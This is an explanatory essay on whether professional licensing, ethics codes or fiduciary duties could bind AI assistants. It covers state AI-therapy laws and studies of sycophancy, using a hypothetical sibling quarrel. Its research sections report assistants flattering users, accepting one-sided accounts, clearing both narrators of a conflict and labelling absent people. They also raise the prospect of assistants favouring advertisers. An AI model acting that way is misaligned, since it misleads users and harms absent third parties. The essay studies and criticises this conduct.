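# Could professional licensing, ethics codes or fiduciary law bind AI assistants?

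## What binds a therapist, and who would be bound in the case of an AI assistant

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that replies in ordinary language to what people write or say. People use assistants for work and to talk about their health, marriages and families, as others do with a therapist. A therapist must follow a professional code and answers to a licensing board, the client and the courts. No equivalent set of obligations applies to an assistant, so scholars and legislators have proposed binding assistants, or the companies behind them, with versions of the rules that bind therapists.

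Most of these proposals are meant to protect the user. But a user may also describe someone who takes no part in the conversation, such as a partner or sibling in a family quarrel, or a colleague. An obligation that protects the user may do little for this absent person, and could even work against them.

In the United States, "therapist" covers several licensed professions, including psychologists, clinical social workers and marriage and family therapists, and each state regulates them separately. This section uses California's rules for psychologists as an example.

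### The licence

Under state licensing rules, only approved people may use a professional title or do certain work. This reserved work is called the profession's scope of practice. A state can protect the title without reserving the work, as California did for "psychologist" in 1958, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Sunset Review Report 2025* (2025). In 1967 the legislature, by then concerned about harm to consumers, also defined the practice of psychology and required a licence for it. An AI company can easily avoid calling its product a "psychologist", but a legal definition of the work might cover the product whatever it is called.

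To become a licensed psychologist in California, an applicant must earn a doctorate, work under supervision, and pass a national examination and then a state one in law and ethics. Licence holders must complete 36 hours of professional development every two years, including four in law and ethics. People without the full licence can do some of the work as psychological associates, but only under a licensed psychologist.

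The state board that grants the licence can also take it away. The summer 2026 issue of the California Board of Psychology's *Board of Psychology Newsletter* describes what happens after a complaint. Staff first check whether the alleged conduct would break the licensing laws. Investigators may then gather records, interview witnesses and consult experts. If the reviewing lawyers find the evidence sufficient, the state Attorney General's office prosecutes the case at an administrative hearing. The early stage usually takes three to six months, and a case that reaches formal discipline takes one to three years. FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code* lists repeated negligence and work outside the psychologist's field of competence among the grounds for discipline. The formal sanctions, from mildest to most severe, are public reprimand, probation, suspension and revocation,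 which means that the "right to practice has ended".

The Board must prove its case by "clear and convincing evidence to a reasonable certainty", a higher standard than an ordinary civil claimant must meet. The Board says the standard is high because discipline can damage a psychologist's career and livelihood. The threat of discipline works for the same reason, since the licence belongs to a particular person who spent years getting it and needs it to earn a living.

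The Board can cite people who never held a licence, though it has no licence to revoke. In December 2025 it cited an unlicensed person for allegedly posing as a psychologist and carrying out psychological tests, ordered the person to stop, and imposed a $500 fine.

### The professional code

A professional code is a profession's written rules of conduct, which a licensing board or an association enforces. For American psychologists, the main one is the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). It contains enforceable ethical standards and general principles, which are aspirations that the association warns against using as grounds for punishment. The code covers only what psychologists do in their scientific, educational or professional roles, so a psychologist who gives a friend bad advice over dinner has not broken it.

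The association can expel a member who violates a standard and tell other bodies about the expulsion. This alone is a modest threat, since it reaches only people who chose to join. The code gets most of its force from governments that write it into law. California law makes the association's principles the standard of care for psychologists, so a psychologist who breaches them can lose their licence even if they aren't a member. Other jurisdictions let the regulator write the rules. The Louisiana State Legislature's *RS 37:2359* requires psychologists, and anyone working under their supervision, to follow the standards that the state board issues. Australia's Psychology Board introduced its own code on 1 December 2025, and the disciplinary council in New South Wales now uses it to assess conduct since that date, according to the HPCA's *The new Code of conduct for psychologists* (2026).

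The American Psychological Association is revising its ethics code. A December 2024 draft, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), includes artificial intelligence and the development of digital therapeutics among the areas of work it covers. The revision was still under way in August 2026, when the task force was due to discuss the current draft at the association's convention, according to the programme in its *Ethics Committee Presents*. Even if adopted, the code would bind only the psychologists who helped to build a chatbot, not the engineers who worked with them or the company that employed them.

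### Duties to the client

A therapist is also a fiduciary, someone entrusted with power over another person's interests who must use it for that person. The person owed these duties is called the beneficiary, who in therapy is the client. In a post for his company TeachPrivacy, Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, quotes a 1972 court decision holding that once one person has placed trust in another, neither may "take selfish advantage of his trust". The rule is strict because the client usually cannot check the expert's work. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, gives the example of a doctor who steers a patient into costly treatment that does no good. The patient cannot tell that the treatment is a poor fit, so the law puts the burden on the doctor.

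The duty of care requires a fiduciary to act with reasonable competence and attention. For psychologists, the American Psychological Association takes this to mean that they must work within the limits of their training, base their judgements on established knowledge and take reasonable steps to avoid harming clients. What counts as reasonable depends on the prevailing judgement of psychologists doing similar work in similar circumstances. A psychologist can therefore make an honest mistake without breaching the duty, if a competent colleague might have made it too.

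The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to serve the beneficiary's interests and not act against them for its own or anyone else's benefit. Erickson is clear that the legal duty concerns self-dealing, which means profiting at the client's expense without the client's consent, and does not require taking the client's side in everything. A therapist who kept a client coming every week for the fees, long after the sessions had stopped helping, would be disloyal in this sense even if the sessions were warm. Psychologists must turn down a role when a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. A Minnesota statute also requires them to tell a client in advance if they stand to profit from a test or device they recommend.

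A psychologist must keep what a client discloses confidential, but may share it with the client's consent, when the law requires it, or, where the law permits, to protect the client or someone else from harm.

A client enforces these duties by suing. A court can order a disloyal fiduciary to pay substantial sums. Solove's post for TeachPrivacy points to a long line of cases in which patients sued doctors for breach of confidence. A licensing board can also act if the same conduct violates the professional code.

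### Liability in court

Clients can also sue for negligence, usually called malpractice when the defendant is a professional. To win damages, the client has to show that the therapist owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent practitioner and thereby caused an injury. A fiduciary claim for disloyalty overlaps with a negligence claim, but it depends on whose interests the therapist's work served rather than how well the therapist did it.

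A client can get compensation only through a civil suit. The California Board of Psychology tells complainants that it does not act as their advocate and that anyone who wants compensation should consult a private lawyer. By its own terms, the ethics code is not a basis for civil liability, and a breach of it does not determine whether a court will award damages. A therapist may therefore lose the licence, owe damages, or both. The standard of proof is lower in court, where a claimant ordinarily needs only to show that something is more likely than not, but the claimant must pay for the case and prove a loss. People other than the client can sue a therapist only in limited circumstances.

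### Who would carry the duty

These obligations do not automatically apply to an AI assistant. Solove writes on TeachPrivacy that doctors and therapists must hold licences and owe fiduciary duties, but "AI currently has none of these things." As a result, Erickson writes, an assistant could favour an advertiser when its interests conflict with the user's, without the user ever learning of it.

One obstacle is that the existing rules address people. A legislature could amend them, but the sanctions would still work by threatening something a therapist wants to keep, such as a living, a reputation or savings. A model has no income to lose and no assets from which to pay damages. If a board revoked a model's licence, the company that sells it would bear the loss, and might have a successor ready within weeks. Critics of fiduciary duties for AI make a related point when they call an assistant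 a tool, since people don't expect loyalty from tools. Erickson replies that assistants, unlike ordinary tools, act as advisers, and that the duty could in any case rest on the companies that design and deploy them. This seems right, but it doesn't settle which company should bear the duty, and in some cases a person would be a better choice. The candidates are the developer, the deployer and a supervising human.

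The developer, the company that trains the model, has the widest control because a change in training alters the assistant's behaviour in every conversation. This behaviour includes sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support. But when another firm builds a product on the model, the developer may not know that the product gives family advice, or to whom.

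The deployer is the company that offers the assistant to users, and it may not be the company that trained the model. It decides how to advertise the assistant, what standing instructions to give it, what records to keep and how to earn money from it. Because it deals with users directly, it is the closest equivalent to a therapist's practice. But a deployer that only rents a model may be unable to retrain it, which limits the duties it could fulfill. This problem rarely arises for the best-known assistants, since OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models and offer them to the public. Where the developer and deployer are separate companies, a badly drafted rule would let each blame the other.

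The supervising human is a licensed professional who uses an AI assistant in practice and is responsible for the results. Current law can already accommodate this arrangement. Under the American Psychological Association's (APA) standard on delegation, psychologists may delegate only work that the other person can do competently, and must see that it is done competently. In October 2025 the California Board of Psychology publicly reprimanded a psychologist over the treatment of a minor. The board found, among other things, that the psychologist had failed to respond to the patient in a crisis and had improperly relied on an untrained answering service. The psychologist had to take at least 24 hours of extra coursework, as well as a course in law and ethics, and repay more than $34,000 in costs. A psychologist could easily rely on a chatbot in the same way, but the APA standard refers to "persons"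 and to their education and training, so it may not apply to software.

Companies could try to avoid responsibility by blaming the supervising human. AB 2575, a California bill on AI in health care that was before the legislature in summer 2026, would stop developers and users of such tools from blaming a clinician who failed to override the tool. A larger limitation is that most people who ask an assistant about their families do so without a clinician involved.

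### Dana and Mark

Suppose Dana quarrels with her brother Mark over their mother's care. She tells a general-purpose assistant her side of the story and asks whether Mark is a narcissist. Then she asks for a message to send to the rest of the family. Her account may be accurate, or it may omit what Mark would mention first, and the assistant can't find out which. "Narcissist" is a common insult and also shorthand for a psychiatric diagnosis, narcissistic personality disorder. If the assistant agrees that Mark is a narcissist and the message says or implies this, relatives who never saw the conversation may treat him differently when the family decides what happens to his mother.

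Any proposed way of binding the assistant or its makers should be judged by whether it protects both Dana and Mark. Dana needs protection from careless advice, from advice that serves the company's revenue at her expense, and from exposure of what she disclosed. Mark has an interest in not being diagnosed in his absence and in not being cast as the villain in a message based on one person's account. He also needs a way to object afterwards, which is difficult because he does not know the conversation took place. A measure that protects one of them may not protect the other. Strict confidentiality, for example, is good for Dana but keeps Mark from learning what she and the assistant said about him.

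A therapist is a better standard for the assistant than a judge, who has to hear Mark before ruling against him. A therapist would also hear only Dana and would be on her side, but must stay within professional competence, rest opinions on established knowledge and, in some situations, consider the safety of people other than Dana. A therapist can also be on Dana's side and still doubt her, and Erickson expects an assistant with fiduciary duties to "gently challenge the user's impulses" where her interests call for it. A therapist could help Dana tell her family what she wants for her mother without deciding what is wrong with Mark.

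## How training and revenue reward agreeing with the user

A therapist talking to Dana about Mark is guided by years of training and by the risk of losing their living if they break the rules. An assistant is trained too, but its developer adjusts it toward replies that people like, and its deployer earns more when people keep using it. Both pressures can favour sycophancy, and an obligation on the companies would have to work against them.

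### From ratings to replies

A language model on its own only continues text. Developers commonly turn it into an assistant using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model toward the replies people rate more highly.

Preference training begins with a rater, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary user, comparing two replies to the same message and picking the better one. Reply A might tell Dana that Mark does sound like a narcissist and that she has every right to be angry. Reply B might tell her that nobody can diagnose Mark from her account, and ask how he would describe the quarrel. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A.

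People cannot rate every reply an assistant might write, so the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each reply a score, r. Under the usual assumption, which *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sets out, the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A 60% preference means odds of 1.5 to 1, so the scores differ by the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41.

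The developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring replies. Left unchecked, this could push the assistant into odd text that happens to score well, so the developer adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) gives the exact optimum:

π(y|x) = π_start(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

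In this formula, x is the user's message, y is a reply, and π(y|x) is the probability that the trained assistant gives that reply. Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one, and it cancels out when two replies are compared. Training therefore multiplies the odds of reply A against reply B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give Dana either reply, and β is 0.1. Three raters in five preferred the validating reply, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Training raises those odds to the power 1/β, or 10, making them about 58 to 1, so the assistant now gives the validating reply about 98% of the time. If 55% of raters had preferred it, the odds would be about 7 to 1. With β at 1, the assistant would give the two replies in the same 60–40 split as the raters' preferences.

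The numbers are illustrative, since developers choose different values of β and may stop well short of the optimum, and raters also judge replies on accuracy, clarity and much else. If 60% of raters had preferred B instead, the assistant would have ended up favouring B by 58 to 1. The same arithmetic applies without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) showed how to train an assistant directly on the comparisons while aiming at the same optimum.

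Much therefore depends on which reply people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses the term "reward tilt" for a gap in score between replies that affirm the user's stance and replies that correct it. Whether a tilt exists is an empirical question that depends partly on how well the reward model detects an accurate correction. This is hard even for factual questions, and in a family quarrel there may be no agreed answer to check against.

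*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that human preference data favors validating the user. The study compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,445 requests for advice from three public collections of human preferences. About 38% of the preferred replies validated the user's feelings or perspective, against 33% of the rejected ones. The preferred replies were also slightly more likely to hedge. These differences are small, but training can enlarge them.

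Preferred replies were no more likely than rejected ones to accept the assumptions built into the user's question. Yet on open-ended advice questions, the models accepted the user's assumptions 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people. Ratings may therefore better explain why an assistant comforts Dana than why it accepts that Mark is a narcissist, which harms Mark more than comforting her does.

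After training, the company chooses which version to release. It can give two versions to different groups of users and see which group gives more thumbs-up ratings or returns more often. Return visits are an engagement metric, a measure of how much people use a product. If people return more often to a version that agrees with them, a company that goes by return visits will choose that version, even if nobody there intended to build an assistant that flatters users.

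The reward reflects Mark's interests only if the raters happen to care about fairness to people like him, or if the developer tells them to. The message is Dana's, and the score predicts what someone reading the reply on her behalf would like. Mark never rates the reply, and he isn't a user who could stop using the product.

### How much more assistants agree than people do

The broadest comparison with human advice is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). It tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, on three datasets. The first contained 3,027 general requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It used only posts where the community had blamed the poster. The third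 contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about when documents were sent.

Another AI model then labelled whether each reply affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the assistants affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases, although the human consensus had not sided with the poster in any of them. They also endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful actions.

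How sycophantic AI seems depends on which people it is compared with. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University agreed that sycophancy is a predictable result of training on users' preferences. But Meng also argued, according to excerpts in the blog post *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis Says, 2026), that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk to each other in real life, where they flatter each other too. For example, a sister who hears Dana's story over the phone may well agree that Mark is impossible.

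In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng's team accepted that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use an assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider all at once. They defended using strangers with no stake in the conflict, since many users see assistants as neutral, and reported that a different baseline of paid online workers gave similar results. Strangers seem a reasonable baseline for comparing an assistant with a therapist. A therapist also has no stake in the conflict, although a good one would rarely announce who was to blame.

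### Siding with whoever tells the story

An assistant that excuses a poster whom Reddit blamed may be applying different moral standards from Reddit's rather than flattering the poster. To account for this, the ELEPHANT study gave models both sides of the same conflict. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the point of view of the other person, who was at fault. They then asked each model to judge the narrator of each version as either "at fault" or "not at fault", using the forum's own abbreviations. A model that applies a consistent standard should not clear both narrators.

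On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model, with GPT-4o at 40% and GPT-5 at 22%. When the models could answer freely, they accepted both narrators' framing in 76% of pairs. If Mark told the same assistant his version that evening, he might well come away believing that he was in the right too.

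*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project (Wang, 2026), found that 52% of the test's rewritten posts had lost important details. A model might therefore clear the second narrator because the rewrite left out the worst part of what they did. When Wang kept only the faithful rewrites, the measured rate fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. The 48% average is probably too high, although the models do seem to favour the narrator.

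Newer models still show the pattern. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran the two-sided test on four newer models in spring 2026. They compared results from each model's application programming interface (API), a direct connection for software developers that researchers usually use for testing, with results from the company's website or app, which most of the public uses. The table shows how often each model cleared both narrators, and how often it accepted the framing of posters whom Reddit had blamed.

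| Model | Cleared both narrators: API | Cleared both narrators: public chat | Accepted framing: API | Accepted framing: public chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% | 63% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% | 45% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% | 63% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% | 62% | 63% |

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini cleared both narrators far more often in the public chat than through the API, while DeepSeek did the reverse. The framing figures are less reliable than the verdicts, which needed no judge because the models could give only one of two answers. In a sample of replies, the AI judge found that 53% accepted the framing, while two human annotators put the share at 31% and 36%.

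Klem and Peters could not tell which part of the public product caused the difference. Companies may add instructions, safety filters and memory to the public product, and some of these additions aim at a warmer tone, which is a plausible cause. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) compared ordinary models with versions trained to be warmer. It added users' mistaken beliefs to factual questions to test whether the models would adopt them. As the title indicates, warmth could make the models more sycophantic.

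The difference between the API and the public product, whatever its cause, matters for deciding who should carry a duty. Deployers control much of what surrounds the model in a public product, and those surroundings may affect the user as much as the developer's training does. A regulator who tested only through the API would have measured less than half of ChatGPT's tendency to clear both narrators.

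Memory can also make an assistant more likely to agree with the user. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people, then asked models for personal advice with and without that history. Adding a short profile of the user from those conversations increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. Even without this effect, an assistant that remembers months of Dana's complaints about Mark has only her account of him.

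How fairly a model treats an absent person may also depend on who that person is. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the ELEPHANT paper, examined posts whose writers the forum had blamed. The models were more likely than average to excuse the writer wrongly if the post mentioned a husband, boyfriend or mother, and less likely if it mentioned a wife or girlfriend. Those models are now old, and the finding may not hold for current ones.

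### What agreement does to a quarrel

The *Science* study also tested how agreement affects the people who receive it, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had blamed the person they were playing, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI model over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers had instructed the model either to endorse the participant's actions or to disapprove of them.

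The live chat is closest to Dana's situation. Cheng and colleagues found that participants who had talked to the agreeable model rated themselves about one point (25%) higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right. Their willingness to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour, was about half a point (10%) lower. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where the sense of being right rose by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other.

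The absent person is also harmed. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the agreeable one. The agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective. If the same thing happened in Dana's case, Mark might miss out on an apology and never know that an assistant was involved.

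Participants nevertheless preferred the agreeable model. They rated its replies better, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view. The damage can go unnoticed because people who trust an adviser for its fairness have little reason to look for another opinion.

A law that required only that AI assistants disclose they are machines, or that banned a warm tone, would probably leave this harm in place. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less and thought it was worse, but the agreeable reply affected their judgement of the conflict about as much as it affected the others. Making the reply sound more neutral and machine-like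 did not reduce the effect either.

These results are limited because the experiments mainly measured what participants said they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they later made peace. The experiments also compared agreeable replies only with disapproving ones, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from agreement making them less willing. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. Having the assistant stay out of it may therefore fail to protect Mark, since Dana may take its silence about him as agreement.

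### Relationship advice in real conversations

Experiments cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use. The companies hold that evidence, and Anthropic has published some of it. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a sample of a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026. After keeping one conversation per user, the researchers found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 12% of these concerned relationships.

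A Claude model used as an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations but in 25% of those about relationships. Only conversations about spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%, and there were fewer of them. One common failure was agreeing outright that the other person was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. Anthropic gives the example of telling someone that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. Telling Dana that Mark is a narcissist would be the same mistake.

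Part of the reason is that users argue back more often about relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% in other areas. The rate of sycophancy was 18% when users pushed back, twice the rate when they didn't. So even if the assistant first tells Dana that it can't judge Mark, it may give way once she objects and adds ten more things he did.

Anthropic used these findings to train its next models. Its researchers wrote artificial relationship scenarios based on the ways people push back, and had Claude produce two replies to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded the replies against the company's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. This changes the first step of the process described above, because the score is now based on a written standard, which can include fairness to someone outside the conversation, rather than on the judgment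 of a person who may enjoy hearing that they are right.

To test the result, the researchers took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved in areas the new training had not targeted. Another new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was sycophantic less often too.

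Anthropic, which sells the product, supplied the data, the classifier and the definition of sycophancy, and outsiders cannot repeat the study because the conversations are private. The company acknowledges that its classifier may mislabel conversations and that its researchers checked only a small subset by hand. It also can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because much else changes between models. The 25% figure does not conflict with the higher rates in the Reddit tests, because the classifier measured different things and ordinary users are not always in the wrong.

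Despite these reservations, the study is good evidence that a developer can reduce the problem when it decides to. Independent researchers have had more mixed results. In the ELEPHANT study, telling a model to be less validating when appropriate tended to make it stop validating in almost every case or in hardly any. Retraining a small model on examples where people had withheld approval reduced validation and hedging, but the version that Cheng and colleagues trained specifically to question users' framing barely improved at it. So an assistant may stop telling Dana she is right long before it stops accepting her description of Mark without question.

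### Ratings and revenue are separate causes

Rating-based training and revenue create separate incentives that call for different remedies. Training can produce a sycophantic assistant even if the company earns nothing from it. Some of the highest sycophancy rates in the ELEPHANT study came from Llama and Mistral models that anyone can download and run without paying the developer for each conversation. Revenue affects what a company does once it knows about the problem.

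In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, after users complained about its flattery. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, trials with a small number of users had looked favourable. Cheng and colleagues cite the episode as an example of sycophancy going unnoticed until after release.

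The withdrawal also shows that flattery can hurt a company in the market, at least when it is obvious enough for users to mock in public. But Dana is unlikely to complain about an assistant that calmly agrees with her about her brother, and she may not realise that it would have agreed with him too.

A subscription rewards a company for keeping its customers. If Dana pays a flat monthly fee, every extra conversation uses computing power without bringing in more money. The company needs her to renew, and she might do so because the assistant is good at her work, even if its family advice is blunt. Advertising gives a company more reason to keep her talking, since a longer visit leaves room for more advertisements. It also creates the problem Erickson describes, in which the assistant favours an advertiser over the user. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in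 early 2026, while Anthropic announced that Claude would stay free of them.

How much money sycophancy makes is less certain. The 13% increase in the *Science* study measures what people said they would do after one session, and does not show that they would still be paying six months later. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions linked to AI, reports a finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. This correlation may partly arise because people deeply absorbed in a delusion both talk for longer and draw more agreement from the chatbot.

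Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy, because it encourages people to adopt and keep using the product, which gives developers little incentive to curb it. In the letter quoted by Simanaitis Says, Meng writes that a less sycophantic assistant might also seem less empathetic and attract fewer users. Anthropic's retraining shows that a company will sometimes accept that risk voluntarily, but competitors don't have to do the same.

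Fiduciary law might recognise the conflict between a company's revenue and its user's interests, but removing that conflict would not be enough to protect Mark. A company with no advertisements and no interest in how long Dana uses its assistant could still train it on ratings from people who, like her, prefer to be told they are right.

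## Licensing: reserving therapy for humans, or licensing the machine

Licensing controls who may do a certain kind of work, but not a company's training methods or revenue. Between May 2025 and August 2026, laws on AI in mental health care took effect in eight American states, and most of them borrow from the rules that already govern therapists. Some are title rules, which forbid companies to present a chatbot as a licensed professional, and others are scope-of-practice rules, which forbid anyone to deliver therapy by machine. Utah has also begun trying approval schemes, under which an AI system may practise while licensed humans check its work, closely at first and then less often. No legislature appears to have written these rules with someone like Mark in mind.

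### Title rules

Making the forbidden claim breaks a title rule, even if the claim harms no one. The title rule in the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids anyone who operates or provides an AI system from stating or implying that the system can give professional mental health care, or that it is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. The state's Division of Public and Behavioral Health can investigate and sue for up to $15,000 per violation. The same section forbids people without a credential from calling themselves therapists.

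Tennessee's law is a single sentence on advertising, according to Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026). Since July 2026 a company there may not advertise an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, or as able to act like one. The penalty is $5,000 per violation. Unlike the Illinois and Nevada laws, Tennessee's also lets private individuals sue, under the state's consumer protection act. California's rule covers every licensed health profession. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes it as a ban on advertising or functions that imply a licensed professional is providing the advice.

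These rules differ on whether they cover a model that claims to be a therapist without any prompting from the company, for example because a user asked it to play one. Nevada's rule covers the system's own statements only if the company "knowingly" caused or programmed them. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195*, in force since August 2026, has no such qualification and covers an AI system's outputs as well as its advertising and interface. A court would still have to decide whether a company "uses" a term that its model produced unexpectedly. Colorado also forbids companies from suggesting that a user's data has protection comparable to a therapist's confidentiality. This could help Dana, who may be writing things about her family that she would tell only a therapist.

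Pennsylvania is testing whether a state needs a new law. In May 2026 it sued Character Technologies, whose product Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. According to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), one character allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number. The state argues that the company itself practised medicine without a licence, in violation of the Medical Practice Act. It wants a court order to stop this, which the act lets it request without first proving that a patient was harmed. No court had ruled on the claim by the summer of 2026. If Pennsylvania wins, other states could try the same argument under their existing licensing laws.

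A false claim to hold a licence is easy to prove and easy for a company to avoid. But a title rule controls only what an assistant calls itself. An assistant could tell Dana that it is not a therapist, then agree that Mark is a narcissist and write the message to her relatives. The disclaimer would not help Mark. It might make Dana a little more careful with the advice, although knowing that a reply came from an AI made little difference in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

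### Scope-of-practice rules

Illinois enacted the best-known scope-of-practice rule in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* bars any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health", so a product can fall under the ban without using the word "therapist". The Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the act and, after a hearing, can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the degree of harm and the circumstances.

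The act also restricts clinicians. They may use AI to schedule appointments, process bills and keep notes if they take full responsibility for the results. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions, or produce a treatment plan that they have not reviewed. They also may not let it take part in "therapeutic communication" with clients, which includes offering empathy or reassurance to someone in distress in a clinical or professional setting. Oddly, a psychologist in Illinois therefore may not give a client a comforting chatbot to use between sessions, even if the psychologist reads every conversation, while the same client can get comfort at home from a general-purpose assistant that no clinician supervises.

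Rhode Island copied the Illinois structure almost word for word in June 2026, Moen reports, but other states' laws differ. Nevada bans AI systems that are "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. Clinicians there who use AI directly with patients commit unprofessional conduct, and their licensing boards can discipline them. Vermont's law, also from June 2026, forbids companies to offer mental health services, including through AI, unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved research study, according to Digital Health Insights. Manatt Health adds that Vermont's professionals may use AI tools that meet federal privacy rules if they review and approve the services. Maine's law mainly limits what licensed professionals may hand over to AI, according to Manatt.

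Colorado's act is weaker than it may sound. According to a summary by the Colorado General Assembly, the bill as introduced would have made it unlawful for anyone but a regulated professional to offer psychotherapy to the public. The enacted version dropped that ban. It limits how clinicians may use AI and adds the title rule for everyone else. Clinicians may still let AI talk to a client if they take part in the conversation in real time. The sponsor, Representative Gretchen Rydin, told Digital Health Insights that the law requires a licensed human to administer all psychotherapy. This is roughly right for a therapist's practice, but the act does not directly forbid a company to sell a chatbot that does much the same thing under another name. Manatt Health reports that Colorado has separately barred insurers and public programmes from paying for psychotherapy performed by AI, which may matter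 more to a company hoping to do business there.

California nearly adopted a stricter law. Senate Bill 903 would have prohibited AI from providing or advertising therapy and set standards for professionals who use AI, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. The Assembly passed the bill 74–1 and the Senate agreed 40–0, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) lists no override vote, although both majorities were well above the required two-thirds. California still has its title rule but no ban on AI therapy.

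New York's Senate Bill S7263 would make a chatbot's owner liable for advice that would amount to unlicensed practice of law, medicine or psychology if a person gave it. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not be a defence. The bill does not appear to have become law. Manatt Health found that, by summer 2026, no state had enacted a law on liability for AI harm that year, and three lists of states with AI therapy laws, published in October and November, do not include New York.

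### Why published counts differ

Those three lists also disagree with each other. Moen counts six states: Illinois, Nevada, Utah, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026) names Colorado and Maine but neither Rhode Island nor Vermont. The three lists together name eight states, and *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes all of them except Utah.

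| State | In force | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI; companies may not sell users' health information |
| Nevada | July 2025 | No claims to provide care; no systems specifically programmed for it |
| Illinois | August 2025 | No therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it |
| Vermont | June 2026 | No mental health services without a professional, except in approved research |
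| Rhode Island | June 2026 | No therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | No advertising of AI as a mental health professional |
| Maine | July 2026 | Limits on how clinicians use AI |
| Colorado | August 2026 | Limits on how clinicians use AI; no claims to provide psychotherapy |

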